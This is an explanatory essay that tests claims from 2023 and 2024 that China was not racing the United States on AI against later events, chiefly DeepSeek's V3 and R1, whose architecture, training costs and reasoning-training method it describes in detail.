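# Claims that China was not racing on AI, and how they fared after DeepSeek

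## What the argument was about and what "racing" can mean

In 2023 and 2024, some people working on AI safety, and scholars of China whose work they used, argued that the United States and China were not in a race to build advanced AI. They said American companies were years ahead, while Chinese developers faced a chip shortage, strict rules and a cautious government. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that used an approach OpenAI had introduced only four months earlier, and many readers concluded that the argument had failed. People had used "race" to mean several different things, so whether the argument failed depends on which one they meant.

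### The technology

The dispute is mostly about large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, and that can then answer questions, write computer code and hold a conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made them famous. A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it processes its input. Training sets these numbers. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) pointed out in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that more parameters do not by themselves make a better model, because the developer also needs more data and computing power.

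Compute means computing power, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips. Its cost is the main reason few companies work at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given date. Governments can also restrict the supply of chips. Many Chinese labs relied on chips from American firms, and since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of the most advanced ones to China.

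Some developers keep their models' parameters private and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so competitors can build on them directly. A competitor can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Both practices help a fast follower, a developer that reproduces others' advances quickly and cheaply without leading. Its lag is usually measured as the capability gap, which is how many months after the first American model a Chinese model reaches the same measured performance.

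Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody had built it in 2023, but OpenAI and several other companies were aiming at it, and the strongest fears about China concerned who would build it first. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese official who uses it may not be announcing a plan to match human intelligence.

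### "What about China?"

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging AI labs to suspend development of large-scale systems for at least six months, as the Jamestown Foundation recounts. Two weeks later Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, objected to stopping while others carried on. Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, quotes his reason: "it will simply benefit China". In the same interview Schmidt worried that companies were rushing to release systems they did not understand, and he wanted the industry to agree on guardrails.

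The general form of that objection is that China will overtake the United States if the United States regulates or pauses AI. The objection became so common that the podcast Your Undivided Attention built an episode around it.

The best-known instance is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, which was milder than later quotation makes it look because he was describing the risks of a policy he supported. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that could license the most capable models and revoke their licences. Senator Peter Welch, who also wanted an agency, asked what perils it might bring. Altman answered that it could "slow down American industry" and let "China or somebody else" make faster progress, and that it could impose a burden that large companies could carry and small ones could not. Senator Richard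 Blumenthal went further when the proposed moratorium came up, warning that adversaries were moving ahead and that "the world won't wait".

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, pressed the point harder. Toner, Xiao and Ding quote him in May 2023 calling the American position "relatively precarious" and insisting that the country move fastest. In July, according to Time, he told a House Armed Services subcommittee that "AI is China's Apollo project" and that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI tools. Scale sold to the Pentagon, winning a $249 million deal in 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That interest is a reason to check his claim but does not make it false.

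Over the next two years the objection went from a caution to a standard argument against particular laws. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release, warned that it would give China the lead. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". He now called government approval of models before release "disastrous", Tech Brew (2025) reported. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how far ahead the United States was, Altman said it was hard to tell but "not a huge amount of time", according to Fortune (2025).

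### Why denying the race was useful

The objection assumes that regulation or a pause would slow American developers while Chinese developers kept going, that the American lead is small enough for the difference to matter, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever harm the regulation prevents.

An advocate of regulation who attacked the last assumption had to persuade American politicians that Chinese leadership in AI was tolerable, which few were likely to accept. An advocate who said that China was not racing could avoid that argument by granting that a Chinese lead would be bad but replying that it was not a realistic prospect. Toner, Xiao and Ding used their assessment of Chinese AI in this way when they wrote that American policymakers were regulating from a position of strength.

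Chinese researchers had told Toner, Xiao and Ding that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. If the US had paused for six months while Chinese developers continued at full speed, it would have lost roughly a sixth to a quarter of that lead. The same pause would have erased a six-month lead. The loss would have been smaller if Chinese progress depended on copying American research, because the pause would then have slowed Chinese developers too. Toner, Xiao and Ding were arguing for regulation, not a pause, but the same estimate of the lag supported both.

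*Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on the same dilemma, concluded that the American lead and the risks of AI were both large enough to justify guardrails, even if these stifled some innovation.

Other replies depended less on facts about China. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked who had "won" the race for electricity, since Thomas Edison grew rich but the balance of power between countries did not change. His argument depends on AI being an ordinary transformative technology, and many people who wanted a pause believed it was not. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes a different answer from David Krueger, who spoke at protests for a pause. He wanted companies, and then the American and Chinese governments, to agree to pause if the others did too. The United States would never pause alone under that plan, so a close Chinese competitor is no objection to it,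 provided that each side can check on the other. The claim that China was not racing went further, because it allowed the United States to act by itself, but it was also more vulnerable, because a few good Chinese models could undermine it.

### Three kinds of race, and the question of capability

In a state race, a government concentrates money, chips and people to reach AGI before a rival. Wang claimed that China was doing this when he drew his comparison with the Apollo programme. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Altman had made a similar claim in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up; one official decided it was a sales pitch. One sign of a state race would be a government gathering scarce chips into a few large projects. Transformer, whose main funder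 is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, found no concerted Chinese move to centralise compute as of 2026.

In a company race, firms compete to build the most capable general models, whether or not their government has such a plan. When the Chinese search company Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that it was not yet perfect but said he was launching it "because the market demands it". An article in The Wire China describes the race to AGI as one between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

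In a reactive race, each country speeds up because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the other is doing so. Toner, Xiao and Ding recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials made policy on an inflated estimate of Soviet forces. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which one government invests to protect itself, the other reads the investment as a threat and invests in turn, and each round seems to confirm the danger. Transformer gives an example from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House had just published an AI Action Plan whose opening line declared a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A reactive race also makes old predictions hard to judge, since "China is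 not racing" could be true when it was written and become false once Beijing had responded to Washington.

Speakers seldom said which of these they meant. Senator Cory Booker told the 2023 hearing that nobody would pause because "this thing is a race", but he did not name a country. Wang's figure for what "China" was spending is also ambiguous, because "China" could mean the state or its companies. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI, but that comparison does not refute Wang if he was counting government or military money.

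The supposed goal of the race also varied. At the 2025 hearing, Microsoft president Brad Smith said that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. That contest has little to do with reaching AGI first. The Council on Foreign Relations draws a similar contrast between an American bet on vast computing power to reach AGI and a Chinese plan to spread AI through industry. A government can push hard to spread AI through industry without being in a state race as defined here. Arbel and Tokson deny the race for a different reason, arguing that AI has no finish line and that leads in it erode. They accept that the two countries compete, so their title does not mean what a similar title would have meant in 2023.

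Whether a country is racing, in any of these senses, doesn't determine how good its models are. A country can be close behind without a state race. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and R1 followed in January 2025. Arbel and Tokson attribute the short interval to the leakiness of knowledge, since competitors knew where to direct their effort once o1 had shown that the method worked. A capable company can do that without government orders. A country can also race and stay far behind. Baidu rushed Ernie Bot to market under pressure to match ChatGPT, and the first users found that it struggled with basic arithmetic and translation.

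R1 is therefore strong evidence about the capability gap and much weaker evidence about what the Chinese government wanted. Likewise, a cautious speech in Beijing is weak evidence about how soon a Chinese laboratory will match an American one.

### The four premises

Four premises supported the claim that China was not racing. The first was that Chinese models trailed American ones by years. The second was that Chinese developers depended on foreign chips, which American controls would increasingly deny them. The third was that censorship and detailed rules on AI would burden Chinese companies more than anything their American competitors faced. The fourth was that China's leaders were wary of uncontrolled AI or had other priorities. Krueger relied on this last premise when he said that China had shown more interest than the United States in slowing down.

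The arguments about the lag and the chips concern what Chinese developers could do, while the argument about official caution concerns what the government wanted. Regulation is relevant to both, because a rule can hold companies back and also indicate what the government cares about. So someone could be wrong about the lag and right about the government's aims, or the other way round.

### Timeline

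Most of these dates come from Transformer and from Toner, Xiao and Ding.

- **October 2022:** The Biden administration imposes broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2023:** Chinese rules for online services that use generative AI come into force.
- **March 2023:** Baidu launches Ernie Bot.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
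- **April 2023:** Chinese regulators issue a draft of stricter rules on generative AI for comment.
- **16 May 2023:** Altman testifies to the Senate subcommittee.
- **June 2023:** Toner, Xiao and Ding publish their article in *Foreign Affairs*.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1.
- **20 January 2025:** Donald Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI; DeepSeek releases R1 the same day.
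- **21 January 2025:** Wang tells Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **March 2026:** The Chinese government publishes its 15th Five-Year Plan, with a brief reference to exploring paths towards general AI.
- **September 2026:** After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announces an AI dialogue with Beijing, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

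## The claims made in 2023 and 2024

The people who doubted that China was racing made different claims, though critics later treated them as one camp. Some thought that Chinese developers could not catch up. Others thought that the Chinese government did not want AGI, or only that nobody had shown that it did. The doubters included a professor who studies Chinese technology, the president of a campaigning institute and several forum users, and they disagreed about how far behind China was.

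### Neither the resources nor the interest

The most sweeping denial was *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*, an essay that a user named Eva_B posted in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about the risks of advanced AI. Eva_B's main claim was that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing to build AGI "primarily via scaling Large Language Models", which means training ever larger models on more chips. This did not rule out China pursuing AGI by other routes, but the last paragraph of the essay drops the qualification and flatly denies that the two countries are in an AGI race. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post that collects failed predictions, quotes the main claim without the words about scaling.

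The argument about resources starts with chips. A model like GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, needed a large cluster of data-centre chips. Chinese factories could not make them, and Eva_B wrote that Chinese companies had not been able to buy them since October 2022. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind. Eva_B thought it extremely unlikely that China would build its own industry. The state had been trying since the 1990s, and two big projects from that decade had produced one company, which was still making chips with technology from the mid-2000s. Eva_B also expected Beijing to spend less on chips, and the gap to widen, because of China's ageing population, rising wages and concerns about food security.

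A footnote to the essay weakens this claim considerably. In it, Eva_B conceded that the controls were not having much effect yet, because Chinese companies could still buy the H800, a chip that Nvidia had adapted for the Chinese market by slowing the connections between chips. Eva_B predicted that these slow connections would keep China from training models much larger than those of 2023. That prediction is more worth testing than the claim in the main text, which was already wrong by Eva_B's own account.

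Eva_B's argument about interest is that the Chinese Communist Party cares above all about stability, and nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model will never mention a forbidden subject. Any powerful Chinese model, Eva_B wrote, would sooner or later bring up something like the Tiananmen Square massacre. Eva_B read the draft rules of April 2023 as a complete ban on such models, and expected the party to prefer narrow, controllable systems for censorship and surveillance. Eva_B therefore made an unusually clear forecast that either Chinese models would stay weak, or a developer would release a strong one, it would cause a scandal and the government would shut it down. Eva_B did not consider that a developer might censor a strong model well enough for the government to tolerate it.

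The essay ends by telling AI companies that if they were speeding up because of China, their concerns were unfounded and they should stop.

### What the commenters objected to

Readers raised most of the later objections immediately. One commenter distrusted the categorical tone and proposed judging China by what it did instead of what it said it wanted. The commenter noted that China did a lot of research on large language models for a country that supposedly had no interest in them. It had also built 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers with inferior chips, by using more of them. The commenter expected the claim that China was not racing to prove wrong, like the claim that Russia had no plans to invade Ukraine.

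Another reader answered that China had built most of those supercomputers before the October 2022 controls. The reply was that a restriction that won't hold China back until later reassures only people who think AGI is a long way off. Someone else pointed out that Chinese companies could rent data centres abroad, as the developers of the Abu Dhabi model Falcon had done.

These facts mostly reflect the preferences of researchers and companies. A professor who publishes on language models is not carrying out a state plan to reach AGI, and a country can own many supercomputers for weather forecasting and physics. The objection was therefore good evidence against "no interest" if the phrase covered everyone in China, but weaker evidence if it meant the party leadership, Eva_B's main subject.

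The same commenter raised a second objection, unrelated to how advanced China was. Eva_B's argument assumes that Chinese officials would notice that a powerful model was uncontrollable and refuse to allow it, but that American companies would be less careful. The commenter saw no reason to assume this difference. The commenter agreed that the United States would easily win if both countries raced but, unlike Eva_B, thought that China would go ahead if the United States stopped.

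### How many years behind

The *Foreign Affairs* article by Toner, Xiao and Ding is much narrower. It covers language models and American regulation, and does not discuss AGI or whether Beijing wanted it. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

People remembered the claim that China "trails years, not months" behind in language models. The three authors relied on Chinese researchers' estimate of two or three years and on a study of Chinese models, in which they found 17 that used Nvidia chips and only three built with Chinese ones. They also thought that Chinese labs depended on foreign research, so a slowdown elsewhere would probably reach China too. Start-ups were moving abroad to escape regulation at home and to reach foreign investors. Censorship forced developers to choose between a useful chatbot and a safe one. A Chinese chief executive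 joked to Xiao that the models were not allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989.

They hedged more than their later reputation suggests. They noted that Chinese groups could still legally rent advanced American chips through cloud providers such as Amazon. They wrote that China's rules "could prove" a real impediment and that its developers "may yet turn a corner". They forecast only that China did not appear poised to surge ahead.

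Jeffrey Ding, the third author, is a political scientist at George Washington University who publishes a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. He was correcting what he saw as a habit of overestimating China, not campaigning to stop anything. In the same month, Ding gave a shorter lag in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. He said Chinese labs had matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about one and a half to two years after its release. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that Chinese models were closer to one year behind than five.

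The two estimates measure different things. Ding measured how long it took to match one old model, while the Chinese researchers were guessing at the gap with the best American models of 2023. Still, one of the people who wrote "years, not months" was working with a figure as low as eighteen months, which is relevant to any test of that claim.

Ding attributed the lag partly to incentives. The best Chinese labs belonged to companies that expected them to earn money, so they put resources into a large model only after someone else had shown it would work. OpenAI and DeepMind had more freedom to experiment. He also doubted that more computing power would be enough. ChatGPT owed much to a technique in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Among 26 language models in his review, Ding found no Chinese example of this, although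 the review stopped in 2022 and he acknowledged that he might have missed one.

He disagreed with Eva_B about the draft rules of April 2023. He pointed out that Chinese regulators often soften a draft, as they had with an earlier cybersecurity law, and expected them to do so again. But he expected that companies would still have to answer for politically sensitive output, which he thought might push them away from public chatbots and towards products for businesses.

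People who wanted to slow AI down quickly took up Ding's work. He and the journalist Karen Hao were the guests on *The AI ‘Race’*, an episode about China that the Center for Humane Technology released on its podcast *Your Undivided Attention* on 31 August 2023. The centre had to publish a correction because Ding had told listeners that the chip controls applied only to military users. The mistake mattered because the chip shortage was one of the main reasons for thinking that China would stay behind.

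### The middle-income argument

Nathan Barnard's *China-AI forecasts*, posted on LessWrong on 26 February 2024, reached a similar conclusion without discussing any Chinese model. Barnard thought that without significant political reform, China was very unlikely to seriously challenge American and allied companies in the race for transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. He also thought such reform was very unlikely while Xi Jinping was alive. In his view, China did not need democracy to compete, but it probably did need the rule of law.

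Barnard reasoned that a poor country can grow by copying established technologies such as steelmaking, which requires savings, cities and protection from violence. In his view, to become rich it has to develop technology near the frontier, and new companies have to be able to compete with old ones, which is difficult where a political elite lives off monopolies. Leaving aside countries that grew rich on oil, he counted only South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong as having gone from poor to rich in seventy years. Of the 53 rich countries and territories on his list, which excluded oil states and microstates, only Singapore and Hong Kong were not democracies. China's income per person was close to the world average.

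This evidence is about whether the average Chinese person will become rich, so it bears only indirectly on AI. Barnard argued that a rich China would probably be able to compete, but it does not follow that a middle-income China could not, because a country of that size can have a few excellent companies and many poor villages. He planned a second post on China's AI efforts, so he made the forecast before setting out the most direct evidence. He also assumed there was a race, and claimed that China would lose it.

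### If America races, China will

Max Tegmark leads a research group at MIT and is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. In October 2024, *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark 2024) attacked a strategy that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and deny its rivals chips until those rivals had more to gain by joining than by competing.

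Tegmark wrote that if the West pursues the entente strategy, this "virtually guarantees that China will too". He was predicting that China would race in response, and did not say in the essay that it was staying out of a race. His main objection to the strategy hardly depends on China. He calls the race a suicide race because he thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both countries lose whichever gets there first.

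In the comments, Tegmark went further, writing that Chinese leaders seemed, if anything, more worried about an AI catastrophe than Western ones. He argued that the Communist Party had no interest in letting a Chinese company build something that could overthrow it, and that the American government was in the same position, so each would restrain its own companies without a treaty. But he admitted that neither leadership fully understood this yet, so his argument was a prediction about what they would do once they understood it. One commenter considered the evidence of Chinese concern fairly weak. Another, named Akash, asked what Tegmark would recommend if it became clear that China was going for AGI as fast as it could. Tegmark repeated the argument from self-interest and did not say what evidence would change his mind.

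### "I'm not asserting"

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, contradicted the claim that China was not racing, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in his newsletter, Obsolete. He had searched the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The report therefore contained no evidence for Helberg's claim. Lovely wrote, "I'm not asserting that China is definitively NOT rushing to build AGI," but he asked why, if solid evidence existed, the commission had left it out.

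Lovely also considered the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030. But he found its target for the size of the industry, one trillion yuan, only slightly more ambitious than ordinary market forecasts. A government that expected AGI would presumably have set a higher target. He also cited a party document from July 2024 that the China specialist Matt Sheehan took as the clearest sign so far that worries about AI safety had reached the leadership. Lovely warned that governments exaggerate their willingness to cooperate, so he did not treat the document as proof. The 2017 target is also weak evidence of what the leadership wanted after ChatGPT.

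Tegmark (2024) responded to the commission on 20 November in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. He repeated that nobody knew how to control AGI, and did not address China's intentions.

Lovely soon added a much stronger claim to his article. It came from a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on AI, who was relaying what the podcaster Steve Hsu had said after visiting Shanghai and Beijing. In Gwern's account, there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and "no race". Officials were occupied with chips, Taiwan and the shrinking population, and nobody would propose spending a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic approval from the top. He wrote that Chinese leaders were relaxed because they expected to catch up a few years later and make the money then. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two, since he thought a victory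 would only persuade everyone else to start racing.

Hsu was a useful source for this claim because, as Gwern noted, he had spent years predicting that China would overtake the West. But a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum went back to the transcript and thought Gwern's summary had lost something. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* includes the passage, in which Hsu describes a "quiet confidence" that America cannot stop China's rise and that China will not fall far behind "in the race for AGI". Gwern had glossed this confidence as apathy. Hsu also mentions national plans to build and power data centres and to produce the chips for them. A government with such plans may still be a fast follower, but "they aren't dumping the money into it" is a poor summary of them.

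### Always six months behind

Gwern's *The State of Chinese AI* (2024), a longer argument published the same month, began as an answer to the economist Scott Sumner, who had asked whether advanced chips were cheap in Chinese markets because sanctions were leaking or because few people wanted the chips. Gwern thought the reason was mostly weak demand, and offered "an extreme bear case" for the sake of argument.

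The case does not depend on the export controls keeping chips out. Gwern guessed that mainland China already had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H100s, which the controls covered. But they were scattered, a dozen in one place and a thousand in another, and training a frontier model requires a single owner to connect a huge number of them and run them together for months. That takes a working data centre, which smugglers cannot deliver. Without one, Chinese developers could only train small models or run existing ones, in a market where competitors gave similar products away and profits were close to zero.

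Gwern thought lifting the sanctions would not change much, because the deeper problem was a lack of ambition. Investors could demand that a failed founder repay them out of personal savings, officials had other priorities, and the fate of Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder who vanished from public view in 2020, deterred other founders. Companies therefore copied whatever had already worked in the West. The essay, which came out two months before R1, describes DeepSeek as the maker of cheap open models that were good for "only some things".

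Gwern's forecast was almost the reverse of "years, not months". Gwern expected Chinese AI to stay "just 6 months behind", reaching each Western achievement after the frontier had moved on, though catching up might become harder as training runs grew. This is the easiest of the texts to check, because Gwern gave readers three questions to ask themselves after six, twelve and eighteen months. Gwern was also less committed to the forecast than the other authors were to theirs. Gwern knew no Mandarin, did not "necessarily believe all this too strongly", and wanted to defend the milder claim that it was far from obvious that there was a real AI arms race with China.

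### Two remarks with missing context

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* also criticizes two better-known people. One is Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post quotes him as saying there is "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy did not dispute the wording in a reply to the post, but described it as one line from a podcast two years earlier, which would date it to about 2023.

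It is less certain which podcast it was. Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research* (2023), published on 20 April, fits the date and the subject. The interviewer opened by ranking the developers, with Chinese companies at the bottom, and Leahy began his answer by adjusting the order at the top. But nothing ties the quoted line to that conversation. The line starts with "No", so he was answering a question. Without that question, it is hard to know whether he meant the risk that China would build AGI first, the risk over the next year or two, or something else.

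The other person is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. The post's text names him but doesn't quote him, and a commenter's paraphrase is not enough to judge him by, so he gets no score.

### How to score them

The verdicts are based on what each author wrote, including any hedges, not on later summaries by others. Where an author made a claim both with and without a qualification, as Eva_B did, each version gets its own verdict. Present-tense claims are judged by the facts at the time. Forecasts with a date are judged at that date, and those without one are judged on the record up to October 2026, so their verdicts may change.

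- **Held:** the evidence agrees with the statement.
- **Failed:** the evidence contradicts it.
- **Partly held:** one part was right and another wrong, or the direction was right and the size badly off.
- **Untestable:** no public evidence could settle it, its terms are too vague, or it starts with an "if" that never came true.

A hedged statement can still be false, but the wording shows how strongly the author committed to it, so "extremely low" probability counts for more than "may". None of these texts gives a numerical probability for its main claim about China, so the claims can't be scored the way forecasting tournaments score predictions.

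A test of whether China was racing should be able to prove either side wrong. In 2025, when a critic pressed him for such a test, Lovely suggested measuring how concentrated computing power was in state-owned or state-contracted projects. That test would miss a race between companies, so the table identifies which kind of race a claim concerns where this matters. It also includes Helberg's claim and Alexandr Wang's 2023 claim to Congress, because people who said that China was racing should have to meet the same standard.

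| Who | Statement to test | When it applies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva_B | Slow chip connections keep China from training models much larger than those of 2023 | No end date | A much larger Chinese model trained on permitted chips |
| Eva_B | Beijing spends less on building a chip industry | No end date | Rising state spending on chips |
| Eva_B | Chinese models stay weak, or the government shuts down the strong one | No end date | A strong model that the government tolerates |
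| Eva_B | The party has no interest in reaching AGI by scaling language models | 2023 | Official plans or money for that purpose |
| Eva_B | The two countries are not in an AGI race of any kind | 2023 | A state race, or Chinese companies competing to build AGI |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | Chinese language models trail by years, not months | June 2023 | A Chinese model that matched an American one less than a year old |
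| Toner, Xiao and Ding | China is not poised to surge ahead | From June 2023, no end date | A clear Chinese lead |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | If innovation slows elsewhere, it slows in China | Only if it slows elsewhere | Chinese progress that continues regardless |
| Ding | Regulators soften the April 2023 draft but keep companies responsible for political content | The final rules | Final rules as strict as the draft, or no such responsibility |
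| Leahy | No appreciable risk comes from non-Western countries | About 2023 | Depends on what "appreciable" and "risk" meant |
| Barnard | Without reform, China cannot seriously challenge for transformative AI | Xi's lifetime | A serious Chinese challenger without reform |
| Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* | If the West races, China will race too | Only if the West races | A Western race that China declines to join |
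| Lovely, in Obsolete | The commission's report has no evidence that China is racing to AGI | November 2024 | Such evidence in the report |
| Gwern's comment | China has no Manhattan Project for AGI and is not spending heavily on AI | November 2024 | A state project, or heavy spending, at that date |
| Gwern, in *The State of Chinese AI* | China keeps catching up and never leads | 6, 12 and 18 months from November 2024 | Chinese models or data centres that lead the world |
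| Helberg | China is racing towards AGI | November 2024 | For a state race, no concentration of money, chips and people |
| Wang | AI is China's Apollo project | July 2023 | The same |

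## DeepSeek's 2025 releases and the claim that China could only imitate

Toner, Xiao and Ding had expected a slowdown elsewhere to reach China too, because they saw Chinese progress as relying heavily on reproducing and adjusting published foreign research. In the three years before their article, Chinese labs had built systems similar to OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, each time after the American or British original.

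People who favoured a slowdown took up the argument. An online FAQ on AI safety, *If the US slows down AI research won't China just get there first?*, lists it among several reasons to doubt that China would overtake the United States. It says only that Chinese work "seems" to rely on foreign research, so an American slowdown "might" slow China too. Counts of models were consistent with the argument. The Washington think tank ITIF (2024) put the number of notable machine-learning models in 2023 at 61 for the United States and 15 for China. But such counts don't show where the ideas in a model came from.

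Others disagreed or were unsure. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes a Microsoft executive who told a reporter, "I don't believe for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a forum post from September 2023, treats it as an open question how much American progress boosts Chinese progress.

The argument combines a description of Chinese labs in 2023 with a prediction about what they would do if new Western work stopped appearing. DeepSeek's record is direct evidence about the description but only indirect evidence about the prediction.

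### From a hedge fund to V2

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. Charles Mok of Stanford writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been buying thousands of Nvidia chips since 2021 and started DeepSeek as a side project in 2023. He hired recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities and largely let them choose their own tasks.

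Liang accepted that most other Chinese companies were used to following, and he thought they lacked confidence and organisation more than money. Ding had blamed the same habit on commercial incentives. DeepSeek's hedge fund backing may have given it more freedom to experiment, but one company is too few to test Ding's explanation.

*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced the training method that DeepSeek later used for R1. V2 followed the same year, and Mok reports that Liang said it set off a price war with ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. DeepSeek could run V2 cheaply partly because it compressed the data a model stores about text it has already processed. V3 uses the same technique and stores 576 numbers per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 32,768 for a standard design with V3's published dimensions.

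### How V3 works

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, which means it uses all 405 billion of its parameters to process each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

Of V3's 61 layers, 58 each contain 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. It then adds up those eight experts' outputs, weighted by score. If it picked only two experts, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their outputs would count for 75% and 25%.

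The experts sit on different chips, so if the model keeps choosing the same few, their chips fall behind while the rest wait. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse at its real task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustment that affects only which eight experts the layer picks. After every training step, it lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a model with about 229 billion parameters. With its own method, the model scored 74.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, up from 70.7% with the penalty, but its score on a test of general knowledge was slightly lower, at 67.2% compared with 68.3%.

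Two other savings came from engineering. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. The chips added up these short numbers too coarsely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the engineers moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. DeepSeek also wrote software that moved data and calculated at the same time. With the experts spread over many machines, moving data took about as long as calculating, and doing both at once avoided most of the delay. This software was one way to work around the slow connections between chips, which Eva_B had expected to keep Chinese models small.

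### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour, and DeepSeek assumed that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. The main stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 180,000 per trillion tokens, and lasted about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the last stage, which turned it into a usable assistant, took 5,000.

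DeepSeek's figure estimates the cost of renting chips for one successful training run. At $4 an hour, the same run would have cost over $11 million. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. Mok cites unnamed experts who told Reuters that the chips for the earlier stages could have cost more than $1 billion, but nobody can check that guess. He knew of no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's number, but thought the company had chosen the accounting method that made it look most economical.

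Commentators compared the figure for training V3 with several different costs. Huw Roberts, in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, compared it with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an estimate of about $100 million for the same model. Either comparison makes V3 look remarkably cheap, and both at least cover the training of a single model. Mok objected to a worse comparison, between DeepSeek's rental cost for one training run and everything that American companies were spending on chips and data centres.

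Many people also cited the $5.6 million as the cost of R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3. In a later revision of the R1 paper, DeepSeek estimated that the additional training cost $294,000, for 147,000 GPU-hours at the same $2 an hour. The two figures add up to roughly $5.9 million, again excluding preliminary work, which for R1 included experiments on a smaller model.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 to reason

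R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. DeepSeek explained how it trained R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper that *Nature* later published. Developers usually taught models to reason by showing them solutions that people had written. DeepSeek suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover, so it first tried training without them. It gave the base version of V3 questions with answers that a program could check and rewarded it for getting them right, which produced an experimental model called R1-Zero.

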